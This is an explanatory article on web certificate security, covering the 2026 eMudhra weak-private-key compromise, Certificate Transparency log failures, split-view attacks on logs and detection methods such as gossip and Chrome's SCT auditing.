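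*Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack* (Birge-Lee, 2026) credits the change with limiting the damage from an attack on eth.limo, a service for websites linked to cryptocurrency. On 17 April 2026 an attacker took over the domain's DNS by changing which name servers answered for it. The domain used DNSSEC, and software that checks signatures had kept a copy of the old fingerprint, so it still required signatures that the attacker could not make.

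That protection lasts only until the stored copies expire. After that, an attacker who controls the registry can make false records pass, because the fingerprint comes from the registry and the attacker can delete it or replace it with the fingerprint of their own key. DNSSEC is a better defence against someone who breaks into a single owner's account than against someone who has taken over a country's entire domain ending.

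DNSSEC also requires the registry to take part. CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana* reports that about 99% of measured internet users in Ghana rely on services that check DNSSEC signatures. But at the end of October 2026, a month after the hijack, .gh was still unsigned, so those services could not use DNSSEC to verify google.com.gh or any other .gh domain.

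## eMudhra, 2026: signing keys that anyone could work out

CAA records, tests from several places and DNSSEC help a CA refuse a bad request, but they don't stop a forger who has the CA's own signing key. In October 2026 a researcher showed that anyone could work out eight keys belonging to eMudhra, a Bengaluru company and one of the few Indian CAs that the main browsers trusted.

The keys belonged to eight intermediate certificates that eMudhra had created in April 2025. Six could sign certificates for any website, and two for software publishers. Hanno Böck (2026) writes in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* that a full compromise of keys able to issue trusted web certificates had never happened before.

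### A private key of 4

eMudhra's keys used elliptic-curve cryptography, on a curve called P-384. The mathematics of the curve includes a rule for adding two points to get a third. Everyone starts from the same published point, G. The private key is a whole number d, and the public key, which goes into the certificate, is the point

d × G,

or d copies of G added together. This is quick to compute even when d is enormous. Repeated doubling gives 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, and a few hundred doublings and additions are enough for any d.

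Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for getting from the public key back to d. A proper P-384 private key is a random 384-bit number, so there are about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ possibilities. The best general methods need roughly the square root of that number of steps, about 6 × 10⁵⁷, which is far more than any computer could perform.

eMudhra's keys consisted of 47 bytes of zeros followed by a single byte, so d could not be more than 255. To find it, one computes G, 2G, 3G and so on, and stops when the result matches the public key in the certificate. This takes at most 255 tries. Since all eight keys use the same G, a single run up to 237 finds every one of them. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, did this on a laptop in less than a second. The table gives the private keys, which eMudhra had created in two sets:

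| What the key could sign | Set G3B | Set G3C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Website certificates, with a check of domain control | 156 | 230 |
| Website certificates, with a check of the organisation too | 155 | 4 |
| Extended Validation website certificates | 115 | 56 |
| Certificates for software publishers | 66 | 237 |

The point 4 × G is as valid as any other point on the curve, and Helme notes that the certificates pass every structural check. To discover the flaw, someone has to try small numbers as the private key.

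### The key ceremony of 30 April 2025

A CA creates its keys in a scripted procedure called a key ceremony, inside a hardware security module. *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the explanations eMudhra gave Mozilla and Google. The ceremony first produced sound keys. eMudhra planned to export them to data centres in the United States and Europe, for customers who needed their data kept there, so its staff rehearsed the export. The script encrypted each key, decrypted it and put it back into the module.

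The module then held two keys with the same label for each CA. The staff did not realise that the two keys differed or that the second was weak. They used the weak keys to request the certificates, which eMudhra's root signed. eMudhra sent the same requests to Sectigo, which signed a second certificate for each of the eight keys in May. Software that trusted Sectigo's old root therefore accepted the weak keys even if it had never trusted eMudhra.

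Decrypting a key should give back the original key, and eMudhra has not explained how its script produced a tiny number instead. One guess is that the script filled only one byte with random data, because the eight values are scattered across the range of a single byte. eMudhra had not published the script by early November. It appointed the accounting firm KPMG as an outside reviewer, according to webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026). Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public record of the incident, was still open on 10 November.

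During the ceremony, the staff could have discovered the mistake simply by comparing the public keys from before and after the rehearsal, because the same private key always gives the same public key.

Sectigo may have come across a clue soon afterwards. *eMudhra: Invalid CRL signatures* (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2025) records that Sectigo emailed eMudhra on 5 June 2025 about a fault in some revocation lists. eMudhra had signed the lists of six intermediates with the wrong keys, so software could not verify them. These may have been the six website intermediates from April. The number, the date and Sectigo's involvement are consistent with that but do not prove it. If they were the same six, eMudhra had probably signed the lists with the sound keys, whose signatures would not match the weak public keys in the certificates. Anyone who had asked why eMudhra had a second set of keys could have uncovered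 the problem sixteen months earlier.

### From the report to eMudhra's withdrawal

On Saturday 17 October 2026, a researcher who called himself Wayne told eMudhra, Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft that he had the keys. To prove it, he used each one to sign the message "We have a problem here". Anyone can check those signatures against the public keys in the certificates. Dennis Jackson of Mozilla published the message and signatures on a website, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026), which also tracked the repairs.

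The times below are in UTC and come from that site, Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), and Mozilla's announcement, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* (Jackson).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 17 October, 18:05 | Google receives the report and blocks the keys in Chrome that evening |
| 17 October, 20:06 | Mozilla receives the report and finishes blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59 |
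| 19 October | Apple blocks the certificates, and the makers of other lists of trusted roots receive a private warning |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks the certificates, and Google and Mozilla tell the public |
| 21 October | The Indian government has ordered an investigation |
| 22 October | News sites report that eMudhra is leaving the business |

Google blocked the public keys themselves by listing their hashes, which covered both eMudhra's and Sectigo's certificates. On 20 October Mozilla also removed eMudhra's root from the list it supplies to other software. Google said it would remove the root from Chrome.

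The news had started to leak before the announcement. Böck heard rumours on 19 October, found keys belonging to eMudhra on Chrome's block list and soon worked out what was wrong with them. Jacob Appelbaum had discovered the Comodo forgeries from a Chrome block list in much the same way in 2011. This time, anyone who read the list could compute the eMudhra keys while most software outside browsers still trusted them.

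eMudhra (2026) published a statement on 20 October and updated it the next day. The company apologised, blamed an error in a script and said it had found no evidence of misuse, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). It also revoked the eight intermediates. The lack of evidence on eMudhra's side means little, because a forger could have computed a key and signed certificates without ever touching the company's systems. At DigiNotar, investigators at least had an intruder's traces to follow.

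eMudhra described its exit from the global business in website certificates as voluntary, as Greig (2026) reported in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. By then the main browsers had already blocked the intermediates, and Mozilla had removed the root.

### What the empty logs could rule out

Google did have evidence against misuse, at least for its own users. As Helme restates the argument, Chrome accepts only logged certificates, and no website certificate signed with these keys had ever appeared in the logs, so Chrome could not have trusted a forgery by default.

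Fox-IT could not say anything comparable about DigiNotar, even after months of work on its servers. The search was also easier than ordinary monitoring, which requires knowing whether a domain's owner ordered a certificate. There were no website certificates from these intermediates, so even one entry under any name would have needed an explanation.

The argument's premise about Chrome has exceptions. Google states in its policy that administrators of company computers can switch off the check in rare circumstances. Chrome also stops checking if it has not received a new list of logs for 70 days. A forger could have used an unlogged certificate against users in either situation.

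The other premise holds only if the logs are complete. A forged certificate with valid SCTs could have stayed hidden only if two log operators had broken their promises to publish it. Publication delays are less of a worry, because Google published its account almost three days after blocking the keys, and no log may take that long to publish a certificate.

Someone also has to search all the logs, including copies of those that have shut down since April 2025. Google is well placed to do this, and searching by issuer avoids most of the errors that Li and colleagues found in searches by domain name.

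In its first explanation to Mozilla, eMudhra wrote that the new intermediates had never gone into production "except for one". This is consistent with the claim that the logs were empty if that one signed certificates for software publishers, because browsers' logging rules do not cover such certificates. For the same reason, the logs could not have revealed a forged software certificate, so Google's argument does not apply to the two keys that could sign one.

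The conclusion about websites seems sound, and it extends to Safari and the desktop version of Firefox, which also require logging. Firefox began enforcing the rule about three months before the key ceremony. The Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026) similarly said the browsers' safeguard would have exposed any attempt against their users.

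Logging a forged certificate exposes it but doesn't stop it from being used. Before 17 October, anyone could have computed a key, signed a certificate for a bank, submitted it to two logs and used it against Chrome. The logs would have accepted it, and the attack could have continued until somebody noticed the entry and Google shipped a block. Chrome's users were safe because no forger chose to attack them with a publicly logged certificate.

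### Software that checks neither logs nor revocation

Software other than browsers also makes encrypted connections. Helme lists the download tool curl, the programming languages Python, Go and Java, the version-control program git, and the package managers that install software. With default settings, most of these read a list of trusted CAs from a file on the disk, and neither check whether a CA has revoked a certificate nor ask for SCTs. A forger could therefore use a certificate against them without logging it, so finding no forged certificate in the logs would not be evidence that no attack had happened.

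Revoking the eight intermediates did not protect these programs either, since they never check revocation lists. Somebody has to change the file on every machine or release a new version of the program. iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* lists servers, apps and containers as places that need fixing. Containers are packages that bundle a program with the files it needs. A container may include its own old list of CAs, which stays the same when the computer running it is updated.

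Forged certificates could do more harm to software downloads than to web browsing. Many tools install or update themselves by downloading a program over an encrypted connection and running it without checking a separate signature. An attacker who could intercept that connection and forge the site's certificate could run their own code on the machine. Helme adds that companies' automated build systems download software this way while holding passwords and signing keys.

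macOS shows how this can differ within one computer. Apple's system blocked the intermediates from 19 October, but the copy of curl that comes with macOS reads a separate file. On 20 October, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, Apple had not updated that file, so curl still trusted the keys. Updates were ready by then for Ubuntu, Go and a widely used Python package, while those for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, were still pending.

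Jackson told the makers of such software that they needed to change nothing if it reliably checked revocation and refused to connect without an answer. If it could block individual intermediates, they should block these eight. Otherwise, he suggested that they consider removing the roots above those intermediates, which also breaks every legitimate site that relies on those roots. Mozilla's tracker has two reports of Indian government sites that would no longer load, one of them the site where small businesses register. Mozilla closed both as duplicates of the eMudhra incident.

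Microsoft first blocked only the keys. It apparently went further on 26 October, when an emergency Windows update removed six eMudhra roots and one certificate from another CA, according to AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026), a machine-written news summary.

Requiring SCTs in more programs would help, but each program would then need a current list of logs. Some apps have built-in lists that no longer change, so they would eventually reject new certificates. Google's notes for app developers explain that, to prevent this, the frozen lists include two imitation logs whose private keys anyone can download. A developer uses those keys to make SCTs for the app's own certificates. A forger can do the same, so checking SCTs doesn't protect these apps.

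### Forged certificates in Cloudflare's traffic

Cloudflare tried to measure how much the weak keys were used and how much software still accepted them. It published the results on 30 October in *4 real?* (2026). The fullest summary, in Russian, is Antipov's *HTTPS подделали за считаные минуты. Тысячи устройств продолжают верить фальшивым сертификатам* (2026).

Cloudflare's network relays traffic between visitors and its customers' websites, using proxy software that connects to the customers' own servers. From 21 October the company recorded every attempted connection that involved one of the eight keys, and in a week it counted about 22,000. Around two thirds went to test sites set up to check people's defences. Nearly all the rest went to servers whose owners had presumably made the certificates themselves.

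In about 160 of the connections, the certificate was for a different domain name from the one requested, and some of those names belonged to services for household devices. Cloudflare found no sign of interception. The certificates seemed to be installed on the servers themselves, and any client that checked properly would have rejected a certificate with the wrong name anyway.

One forged certificate was dated 20 October, less than an hour after Mozilla made its record of the incident public. Cloudflare cautioned that an attack on a few chosen people would be harder to spot than a mass attack. Its count also began four days after Wayne's report, so it cannot show whether anyone used the keys in the seventeen months before.

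Cloudflare used its bot-detection pages to run about 50 million checks of whether visitors' software would still accept a certificate chain containing a weak key. Up-to-date browsers mostly rejected the chain. WebView, the component that Android apps use to display web pages, accepted it in roughly 30 to 40% of checks. Visitors from large networks, many of them automated programs, accepted it in more than half of checks.

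These percentages do not apply to internet users in general, because a page meant to catch bots gets an unusual number of them. Many of the programs in the sample may also do nothing that an attacker would care about. The trend is more informative, and it shows that repairs slowed noticeably after early progress.

Cloudflare, a well-staffed company, began its own repairs on 19 October with its most important systems. It used AI to search its source code, which helped it find the other affected parts within four hours. By 30 October it had fixed everything it considered a priority, with a few minor tasks left.

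### The check that nobody ran

The certificates were public for about seventeen and a half months before Wayne's report, and in that time anyone with a laptop could have found the flaw without asking eMudhra for anything.

Böck came close to finding eMudhra's weak key. He develops badkeys, a program that looks for insecure public keys, and regularly ran it on every certificate in the Common CA Database (CCADB), a public collection that includes the root and intermediate certificates in use. In November 2025 Theo Buehler suggested that badkeys should also look for elliptic-curve keys with small private numbers. Böck agreed and wrote a script that generated the keys for private numbers up to 16 on the most common curves. Its output, stored on his laptop, included eMudhra's key, whose private number was 4.

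He did not add these keys to the program's block list. If he had, the next automatic scan would have found the match. The list would have missed the other seven keys, but finding one would surely have led someone to test the rest.

Böck had wanted a better method. In December the cryptographer Nadia Heninger suggested the Pollard's kangaroo algorithm, in which the number of steps is only about the square root of the number of candidates. It could search the first trillion values in a few million steps. But it was too complicated to write quickly, and Böck found no existing version he could easily adapt. He spent the following months on flaws in another type of key. The block list already contained keys of 2 and 3 on the same curve, taken from Google's test files.

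Google's root program was also reviewing eMudhra's records in November 2025, and found that the company had filed four certificates from July 2024 in CCADB more than two months after creating them. The limit was seven days. Mozilla Bugzilla (2025) classes this as an administrative oversight. The review compared dates and other certificate details, so a reviewer could complete it correctly without testing a key.

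Wayne eventually found the weak keys with a different tool, and told Böck that he had not seen Buehler's suggestion. By 2022, Google researchers had published a similar program, paranoid_crypto, which included some elliptic-curve key checks thatBöck had overlooked. Nobody can tell whether someone else had tried small numbers earlier and kept the result secret. Since October, many people have searched for other keys of this kind, and Böck knows of none found outside test files.

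## When the logs themselves failed

Google could rule out forged eMudhra certificates in Chrome only by relying on log operators to publish what they had promised. Operators hold signing keys too, and a thief who copied one could make false promises in the operator's name.

Logs have failed fairly often. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which were fatal to the log.

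| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The log signed an SCT but never added the certificate | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for days | 5 | 3 |
| A tree head did not fit the entries or another tree head | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry was corrupted | 1 | 1 |
| An intruder may have copied the private key | 1 | 1 |

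Logs survived lateness and some of the outages. Every failure that damaged the record or exposed the key ended the log.

### Two logs under heavy load

Aviator, one of Google's own logs, usually added certificates about an hour and a half after signing their SCTs. On 16 October 2016 the delay reached 26.2 hours, past the 24-hour limit, and Google's automated monitoring detected it. Hadfield (2016), in *Google Aviator incident under investigation*, blamed a six-hour flood of certificates from a few large submitters, who meant no harm, and flood protection that failed to start. The ranges of late entries listed in the report add up to about 182,500 entries.

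Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team pointed out that the log had eventually added every certificate, so a forger would have gained 2.2 hours at most. Ben Laurie thought the rules were impossible to follow. If valid certificates arrive faster than a log can process them, its operator must either fall behind or turn some away, and he considered both violations. Sleevi replied that an operator may turn submissions away as long as the log stays available 99% of the time.

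Ten years later a similar flood hit Tuscolo2026h2, a log that runs Filippo Valsorda's Sunlight software. Someone had begun copying certificates into it in bulk, which raised submissions from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400. The log checks each submission against a database of earlier ones, and these checks became slow. The part of the program that updates the tree then had to wait behind incoming submissions, sometimes for 30 seconds. For half an hour on the night of 8 August 2026, the log rejected most submissions and took up to 80 seconds to process others. Valsorda (2026) reports in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* that an automatic alarm alerted the engineers, although his own phone had run out of battery and did not ring. The engineers blocked the copier's addresses, and the log recovered at once.

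Tuscolo broke no promises to CAs, because Sunlight signs an SCT only after adding the certificate to the tree. Aviator had signed SCTs first and then fallen behind on adding the certificates. When faced with Laurie's dilemma, Sunlight always turns submissions away, and the CA can try another log. Ayer recommends that all logs add certificates before signing SCTs. He estimates that this and his other recommendations, such as storing entries in files instead of databases, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

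### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor, Cert Spotter, raised an alarm about DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. The monitor had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and computed their root hash, but DigiCert had signed a different root hash for a tree of that size. Ayer traced the error to entry 65,562,066, for which the tree contained the wrong hash (Ayer 2021, *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*).

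DigiCert reported that a single bit had changed before it signed the tree head. Andrew Ayer took the entry's correct hash, tried changing each of its 256 bits in turn, and found that changing the last bit of the first byte, from 10110111 to 10110110, gave the hash in the tree. He suggested in a message to Chrome's policy mailing list that a cosmic ray or something similar had caused a hardware error.

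The earlier example of a log with eight entries shows why this was fatal. Suppose the log stores a wrong value for L6, the hash of entry 6. B is then wrong too, and so is the root. An auditor who has the certificate computes the correct L6, and no hashes the log could send would lead from there to the signed root. The log can still prove that entry 5 is included, because that proof uses the stored, incorrect L6. But a monitor that downloads all the entries can never reproduce the signed root of this tree or any later one.

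DigiCert could not repair the log. It would have needed either a certificate that hashes to the wrong value, which nobody can find, or a corrected tree head, which would have contradicted the one it had already signed. Damage to the stored entries is easier to fix if the tree is intact and somebody has a good copy of the entries. When Let's Encrypt found 370 corrupted entries in one of its logs in March 2022, it retrieved the correct data from Google's copy, according to the incident report *Oak 2022*.

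Cert Spotter would have raised the same alarm if DigiCert had secretly replaced a certificate, but Ayer's test makes that explanation untenable. A different certificate would have changed about half the bits of the hash. The chance of an unrelated hash differing in exactly one bit is 256 in 2²⁵⁶, or 1 in 2²⁴⁸.

### The possible theft of CT2's key

On 2 May 2020 an intruder broke into the systems behind CT2, another DigiCert log, through a newly disclosed flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers. The machine that controlled the log's servers was open to the internet, and the intruder could have used it to get the signing key. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, doubted that this had happened, because the intruder had made no effort to hide and seemed unaware that the key was there. But DigiCert had no proof that the key was safe, so he advised everyone to assume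 it had been stolen. According to DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020), the company had planned to end the log's signing on 1 May but postponed this after feedback from the industry.

Outsiders found the error in Yeti without DigiCert's help, but they could not have learned from CT2's entries that someone had stolen its key. A thief can sign SCTs on another computer, and the log's tree will still pass every test. To detect the theft, someone would have to come across a false SCT and find that its certificate was missing from the log. The public therefore depended on DigiCert to report the break-in, which it did about a day later.

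A log's key is less useful to a forger than a CA's. Anyone with an eMudhra key could make certificates that much software would accept immediately. A thief with CT2's key still needed a CA's signature and, for Chrome, an SCT from one of Google's logs.

### Neglect at Izenpe, WoSign and StartCom

The Spanish CA Izenpe ran a public log and a test log with the same key. On 10 May 2016 Graham Edgecombe submitted a certificate to the test log and received an SCT that Chrome would have accepted as the public log's. Four days later he reported that the certificate was still missing from the public log (Edgecombe, 2016, *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*). A forger could have hidden a certificate in the same way, because few people were likely to be watching the test log.

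Izenpe admitted the mistake and closed the test log, but argued that the mistake affected only one precertificate from a CA that browsers trusted. Ayer had already explained in the same discussion that the log could not stay, because if an operator could excuse two contradictory tree heads by saying that one came from a different log, such contradictions would no longer prove anything. Google removed the log at the end of the month, and Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, gave the two conflicting trees as the reason.

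WoSign and StartCom, which had lost Mozilla's trust as CAs in 2016, also ran logs. In December 2017, reports to Chrome's mailing list said that both had signed SCTs without adding the certificates to their logs. O'Brien (2018), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, reported at least 18 such cases at WoSign, including one certificate that was over a year late. WoSign's explanation was too vague to show how far the problem went.

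StartCom's conduct looked worse. Some of its missing precertificates had appeared in the log months after the original SCTs, which suggested to O'Brien that someone had tried to fill the gaps. StartCom had disclosed neither the failures nor the late additions, and never supplied an incident report. Google disqualified both logs in February 2018.

### How websites survive the loss of a log

According to Ayer, none of the fatal log failures up to Yeti 2022 affected web users, because each certificate has SCTs from several logs and browsers still count SCTs that a log issued before it was retired. Longer-lived certificates once needed more SCTs, up to five for a three-year certificate, because more of their logs might fail before they expired.

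Google applied this even to CT2, even though a thief might have been using its key. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that removing the log completely would have made millions of certificates fail. Google chose a cut-off about a day after the break-in. One participant, Corey Bonnell, asked why SCTs from that day should still count. O'Brien answered that an earlier date would have harmed CAs and website owners without protecting anyone, since every certificate needed an SCT from a sound log anyway.

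Dividing logs by expiry date limits the damage further. The flipped bit affected only the shard for certificates expiring in 2022. DigiCert later lost more Yeti shards, two to database failures in 2022 (DeBlasio (2022), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*) and the 2025 shard to unrecoverable errors (Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*).

These safeguards work only if Google manages its list of logs correctly. SSLMate records that in May 2022 Chrome retired some logs too early and showed errors on some websites.

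#### Uptime and incident reports

Google removed the Certly.IO log in April 2016 because its availability had dropped below 99% (Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*). The log's operator had not deceived anyone, but Google treats downtime as a security matter because an operator who shows different trees to different people could pass off the gaps as outages.

Since 31 March 2024, almost every function of a log, such as accepting certificates or serving entries, has had to meet the 99% availability rule separately over 90 days. Ibarra Lopez (2023), in *New availability requirements for logs trusted by Chrome coming into effect*, acknowledged that several logs from different operators were struggling to stay available. Google took no action over existing shortfalls as long as they did not get worse.

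Operators must also explain their failures in public. Acer sums up Google's expectations as 99% availability, 100% correctness and "101% communication". The resulting reports can be very frank, as Valsorda's is, but no one can force an operator to answer every question. After the CT2 break-in, Matt Palmer asked how DigiCert had decided to leave the control machine open to the whole internet, and which other systems the same people had built. Sleevi and others objected that looking for culprits would discourage honest reports. O'Brien ended the discussion before DigiCert had explained the decision, because Chrome had the facts it needed.

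### Who runs the logs, and who pays

Acer thanked eight log operators in October 2025: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Geomys (which runs Tuscolo), Google, IPng Networks, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia. At least half of them are also CAs, the organisations the logs are supposed to expose. Google requires SCTs from two different operators, but its policy doesn't stop a CA from using its own log for one of them, so a dishonest CA with a log would need only one other operator to collude.

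Several logs from one operator can also fail together. *2015-10-06 Google Log Outage Incident Report* (Eijdenberg, 2015) describes how a fault in looking up a single Google address made four of Google's logs unreachable for 5 hours and 20 minutes on 6 October 2015.

Log operators largely bear the costs themselves. DigiCert describes its logs as a service to the industry, though it also sells a monitoring service and certificates that browsers would reject without logs. During the Aviator discussion, Tom Ritter warned that removing logs for a first mistake would discourage organisations from running them. The cheaper static logs should make it easier for small operators to join, but those operators will still need staff who can respond to an alarm at night.

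#### Google as operator and judge

Google's log policy allows it to remove any log at any time and for any reason. Google also runs logs, and until 2022 it required every certificate to have an SCT from one of them, which made its logs a single point of failure. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, attributes that rule to the shortage of other operators in the early years.

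The Aviator incident tested whether Google would judge its own log fairly. Rob Stradling of the CA Comodo wanted the log to stay and asked, "If Google can't comply with the CT Policy, who can?" In Sleevi (2016), *Concluding the Aviator Discussion*, the Chrome team decided not to disqualify it, noting that Venafi, DigiCert and Symantec had also kept logs after incidents. To answer suspicions of favouritism, the separate Google team that ran Aviator agreed that the log would stop accepting certificates on 1 December. Later cases suggest that Google's log was not treated more gently than others, since none of the four logs that missed the deadline in 2024 and 2025 was lost as a result.

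### Accident or deception?

Ayer attributes none of the 23 failures to deception by an operator. Four have no established cause, but he thinks they probably came from logs that signed SCTs before adding the certificates. StartCom came closest to deception, because it apparently tried to hide its failures. It made some of the missing certificates public by adding them late, but others were still absent when the reports reached Chrome's mailing list.

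Google's Chrome team treats serious violations as if they were deliberate, because it cannot tell from outside whether they were. Ayer could list only failures that somebody had noticed, so his list would not include a case where an operator showed a false tree to a few victims and the real one to every monitor.

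## Split views and how to detect them

A log operator can help a forger hide a certificate in two ways. In an omission attack, the operator signs an SCT for the forged certificate but never adds the certificate to the tree. In a split view, the operator keeps two trees, showing the victim the one with the forged certificate and everyone else the one without it.

A log operator can deceive today's browsers by leaving a forged certificate out of the log. Treitz and Künnemann (2026) report in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that none of the browsers they could assess requests proof that a certificate is in a log. If the victim's software requires an inclusion proof, the operator needs a split view, because it must then have a tree that contains the forged certificate.

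### Two trees of the same size

Take the earlier log with eight entries, where A is the hash of entries 1 to 4, B of entries 5 and 6, and C of entries 7 and 8. Suppose the operator makes two versions of it. In the public version, entry 6 is the real certificate for shop.example. In the victim's version, entry 6 is a forged certificate for bank.example, which changes B to a different hash, B′. The two root hashes are

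- public: H(0x01 || A || H(0x01 || B || C))
- victim's: H(0x01 || A || H(0x01 || B′ || C))

The operator signs both, each as the tree head of a log with eight entries.

Each tree passes every test on its own. The victim's software receives the forged certificate with L5, C and A as its inclusion proof and computes the victim's root from them, so the proof is valid. A monitor downloads the eight public entries, computes the public root and finds nothing wrong. Someone who saved the tree head when the log had four entries can get a valid consistency proof for either tree, since both begin with the same A.

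The two tree heads together prove that the log presented two different lists. Both have the log's signature and give the same size, but their root hashes differ, and a list of eight entries can have only one root hash. Anyone with the log's public key can verify the contradiction without trusting the person who found it. The two tree heads are difficult to bring together because the victim has one and the monitors have the other.

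If the tree heads are for different sizes, the contradiction is harder to prove. Suppose the victim has a head for eight entries and a website has the public head for nine. To compare them, the victim and the website have to ask the log for a consistency proof. No valid proof exists, but the log's operator can stop answering requests and blame an outage. A monitor with a full copy of the public log can check without the operator's help by computing the root of its own first eight entries and comparing it with the victim's.

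### Passing tree heads between browsers and websites

The oldest remedy is gossip, in which observers exchange tree heads to check that they all saw the same log. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski, Laurie and colleagues, 2015) describes how browsers could do this during normal browsing. The browser attaches a recent tree head to its request to a website, and the site attaches one to its reply. An attacker may control the victim's connection to a bank, but the victim's browser will probably also visit a site outside the attacker's control, where the false tree head can be checked against the real log's. Even if a government intercepts a whole country's traffic, a single traveller's laptop could reveal the false tree head when it connects to a site from abroad.

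The researchers simulated a year of traffic in 112 countries, with about 2.5 million participating browsers, or 0.1% of internet users. In the simplest version, browsers and sites exchanged only tree heads and asked the log for a consistency proof whenever the sizes differed. This added about one log query for every 12 encrypted connections (8.58%). When browsers and sites also shared the proofs they already had, the rate fell to 0.0058%. About 70% of browsers then had a tree head from the past day, and 64% still did when google.com was the only participating website.

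Gossip therefore added little overhead, at least in simulation, but it did not solve the privacy problem. Tree heads are the same for everybody, so exchanging them reveals little about a person. But in this scheme the browser also checks with the log that it contains each new site's certificate, which lets the log's operator learn which sites the person has visited. If the log cannot prove inclusion, the browser has to report the SCT to somebody, which again reveals the site. Chuat and colleagues suggested asking for the user's consent at that point.

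The Internet Engineering Task Force considered a draft standard, *Gossiping in CT*, by Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018), with three ways of sharing evidence:

- Browsers return SCTs to the website that sent them, which learns nothing new about its visitors and can pass the SCTs to an auditor.
- Browsers and websites exchange tree heads, much as in the 2015 proposal.
- A browser sends what it has seen to a single auditor that it trusts.

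Returning SCTs protects privacy, but it does not help while the browser is connected to the attacker's server, so the browser has to reach the real site later. The draft expired after its January 2018 version, and browsers never adopted it.

### Collecting tree heads inside the network

Gossip needed browser makers and thousands of website operators to change their software. In *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip*, Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues (2018) proposed that routers and switches instead copy every unencrypted tree head that passed through them. A separate computer, using a connection that the log's operator could not link to any particular router, would later request proof that the collected tree heads were consistent. The operator would not know whether to answer with the public tree or the one shown to the victim.

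An attacker who could tell which routers collected tree heads could avoid them, so the extra work must not slow a router down noticeably. The researchers saw almost no difference with programmable network hardware, even when every packet contained a tree head. A Linux machine using one processor core fell behind at speeds above 2 gigabits a second, and would have needed five cores for 10 gigabits. To estimate coverage, they traced the routes to two log servers for 20 days from about 3,500 networks, which together hold 40% of IPv4 addresses. They concluded that collecting tree heads at a few well-connected points would protect a significant portion of internet users.

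The scheme cannot help a victim if the attacker controls the whole route between the victim and the collecting routers. It also relies on browsers fetching tree heads without encryption. The researchers expected browsers to start requesting inclusion proofs as the system matured, but browsers still fetch neither proofs nor tree heads, so the routers would have nothing to collect.

### Chrome's spot checks

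Google chose a more centralised method, SCT auditing, which it introduced with Chrome 90 in 2021. The browser reports a sample of the SCTs it receives, and Google checks whether the certificates are in the logs. The original design, described in Google's *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, covered only users who had agreed to take part. According to Ristić, auditing works as a safeguard whichever logs a CA uses, and this helped Chrome to drop its requirement for a Google-run log in 2022.

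Auditing can expose both attacks. Google checks the SCT against its own copy of the log, which lacks the certificate whether the operator left it out entirely or put it in a tree that only the victim sees. An operator could still show Google the tree with the forgery and hide that tree from the bank's monitor, but then Google, which runs Chrome, could see the forged certificate.

#### What the browser reveals

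In DeBlasio (2021), *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, Google proposed to extend the checks to everyone who had not switched off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites. By October 2023 it had done so, as Joe DeBlasio of the Chrome team confirmed in a thread started by Wang (2022), *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*. What the browser sends depends on the user's settings:

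| Safe Browsing setting | What Chrome does with a sampled connection |
| --- | --- |
| Off | Nothing |
| Standard | Asks Google about part of a hash, and uploads the certificate, SCTs and site name only if the log entry seems to be missing |
| Enhanced | Uploads the certificate, SCTs and site name |

Under the standard setting, Chrome hashes the log entry and sends Google only the beginning of the hash. Google returns the rest of every known hash that begins the same way, and Chrome checks them for a match. Google learns that the user visited one of the sites in that group, but not which one.

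The group may be very small in practice. In *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (2024), Ryan Lehmkuhl, a doctoral student at MIT, pointed out that Google's analysis had treated all sites as equally popular. More than 95% of page loads go to the million most popular domains, and a group usually contains only about two of those. DeBlasio accepted the criticism but was not very worried. Chrome checks few connections, the queries contain no account details (though Google does see the user's network address), and two candidates still leave some doubt about which site the user visited.

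Tom Ritter had raised a different problem in 2021. The plan was to compare hashes shortened to 12 bytes. A forger working with a log could generate variants of an SCT until one had the same shortened hash as an entry already in the log, and the forgery would look properly logged. DeBlasio thought Ritter was probably right and that Chrome would end up using longer hashes.

#### The chance of catching an attack

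Chrome samples one connection in 10,000. If it checks each connection with probability p and the forger uses the certificate on n of them, the chance that Chrome checks at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

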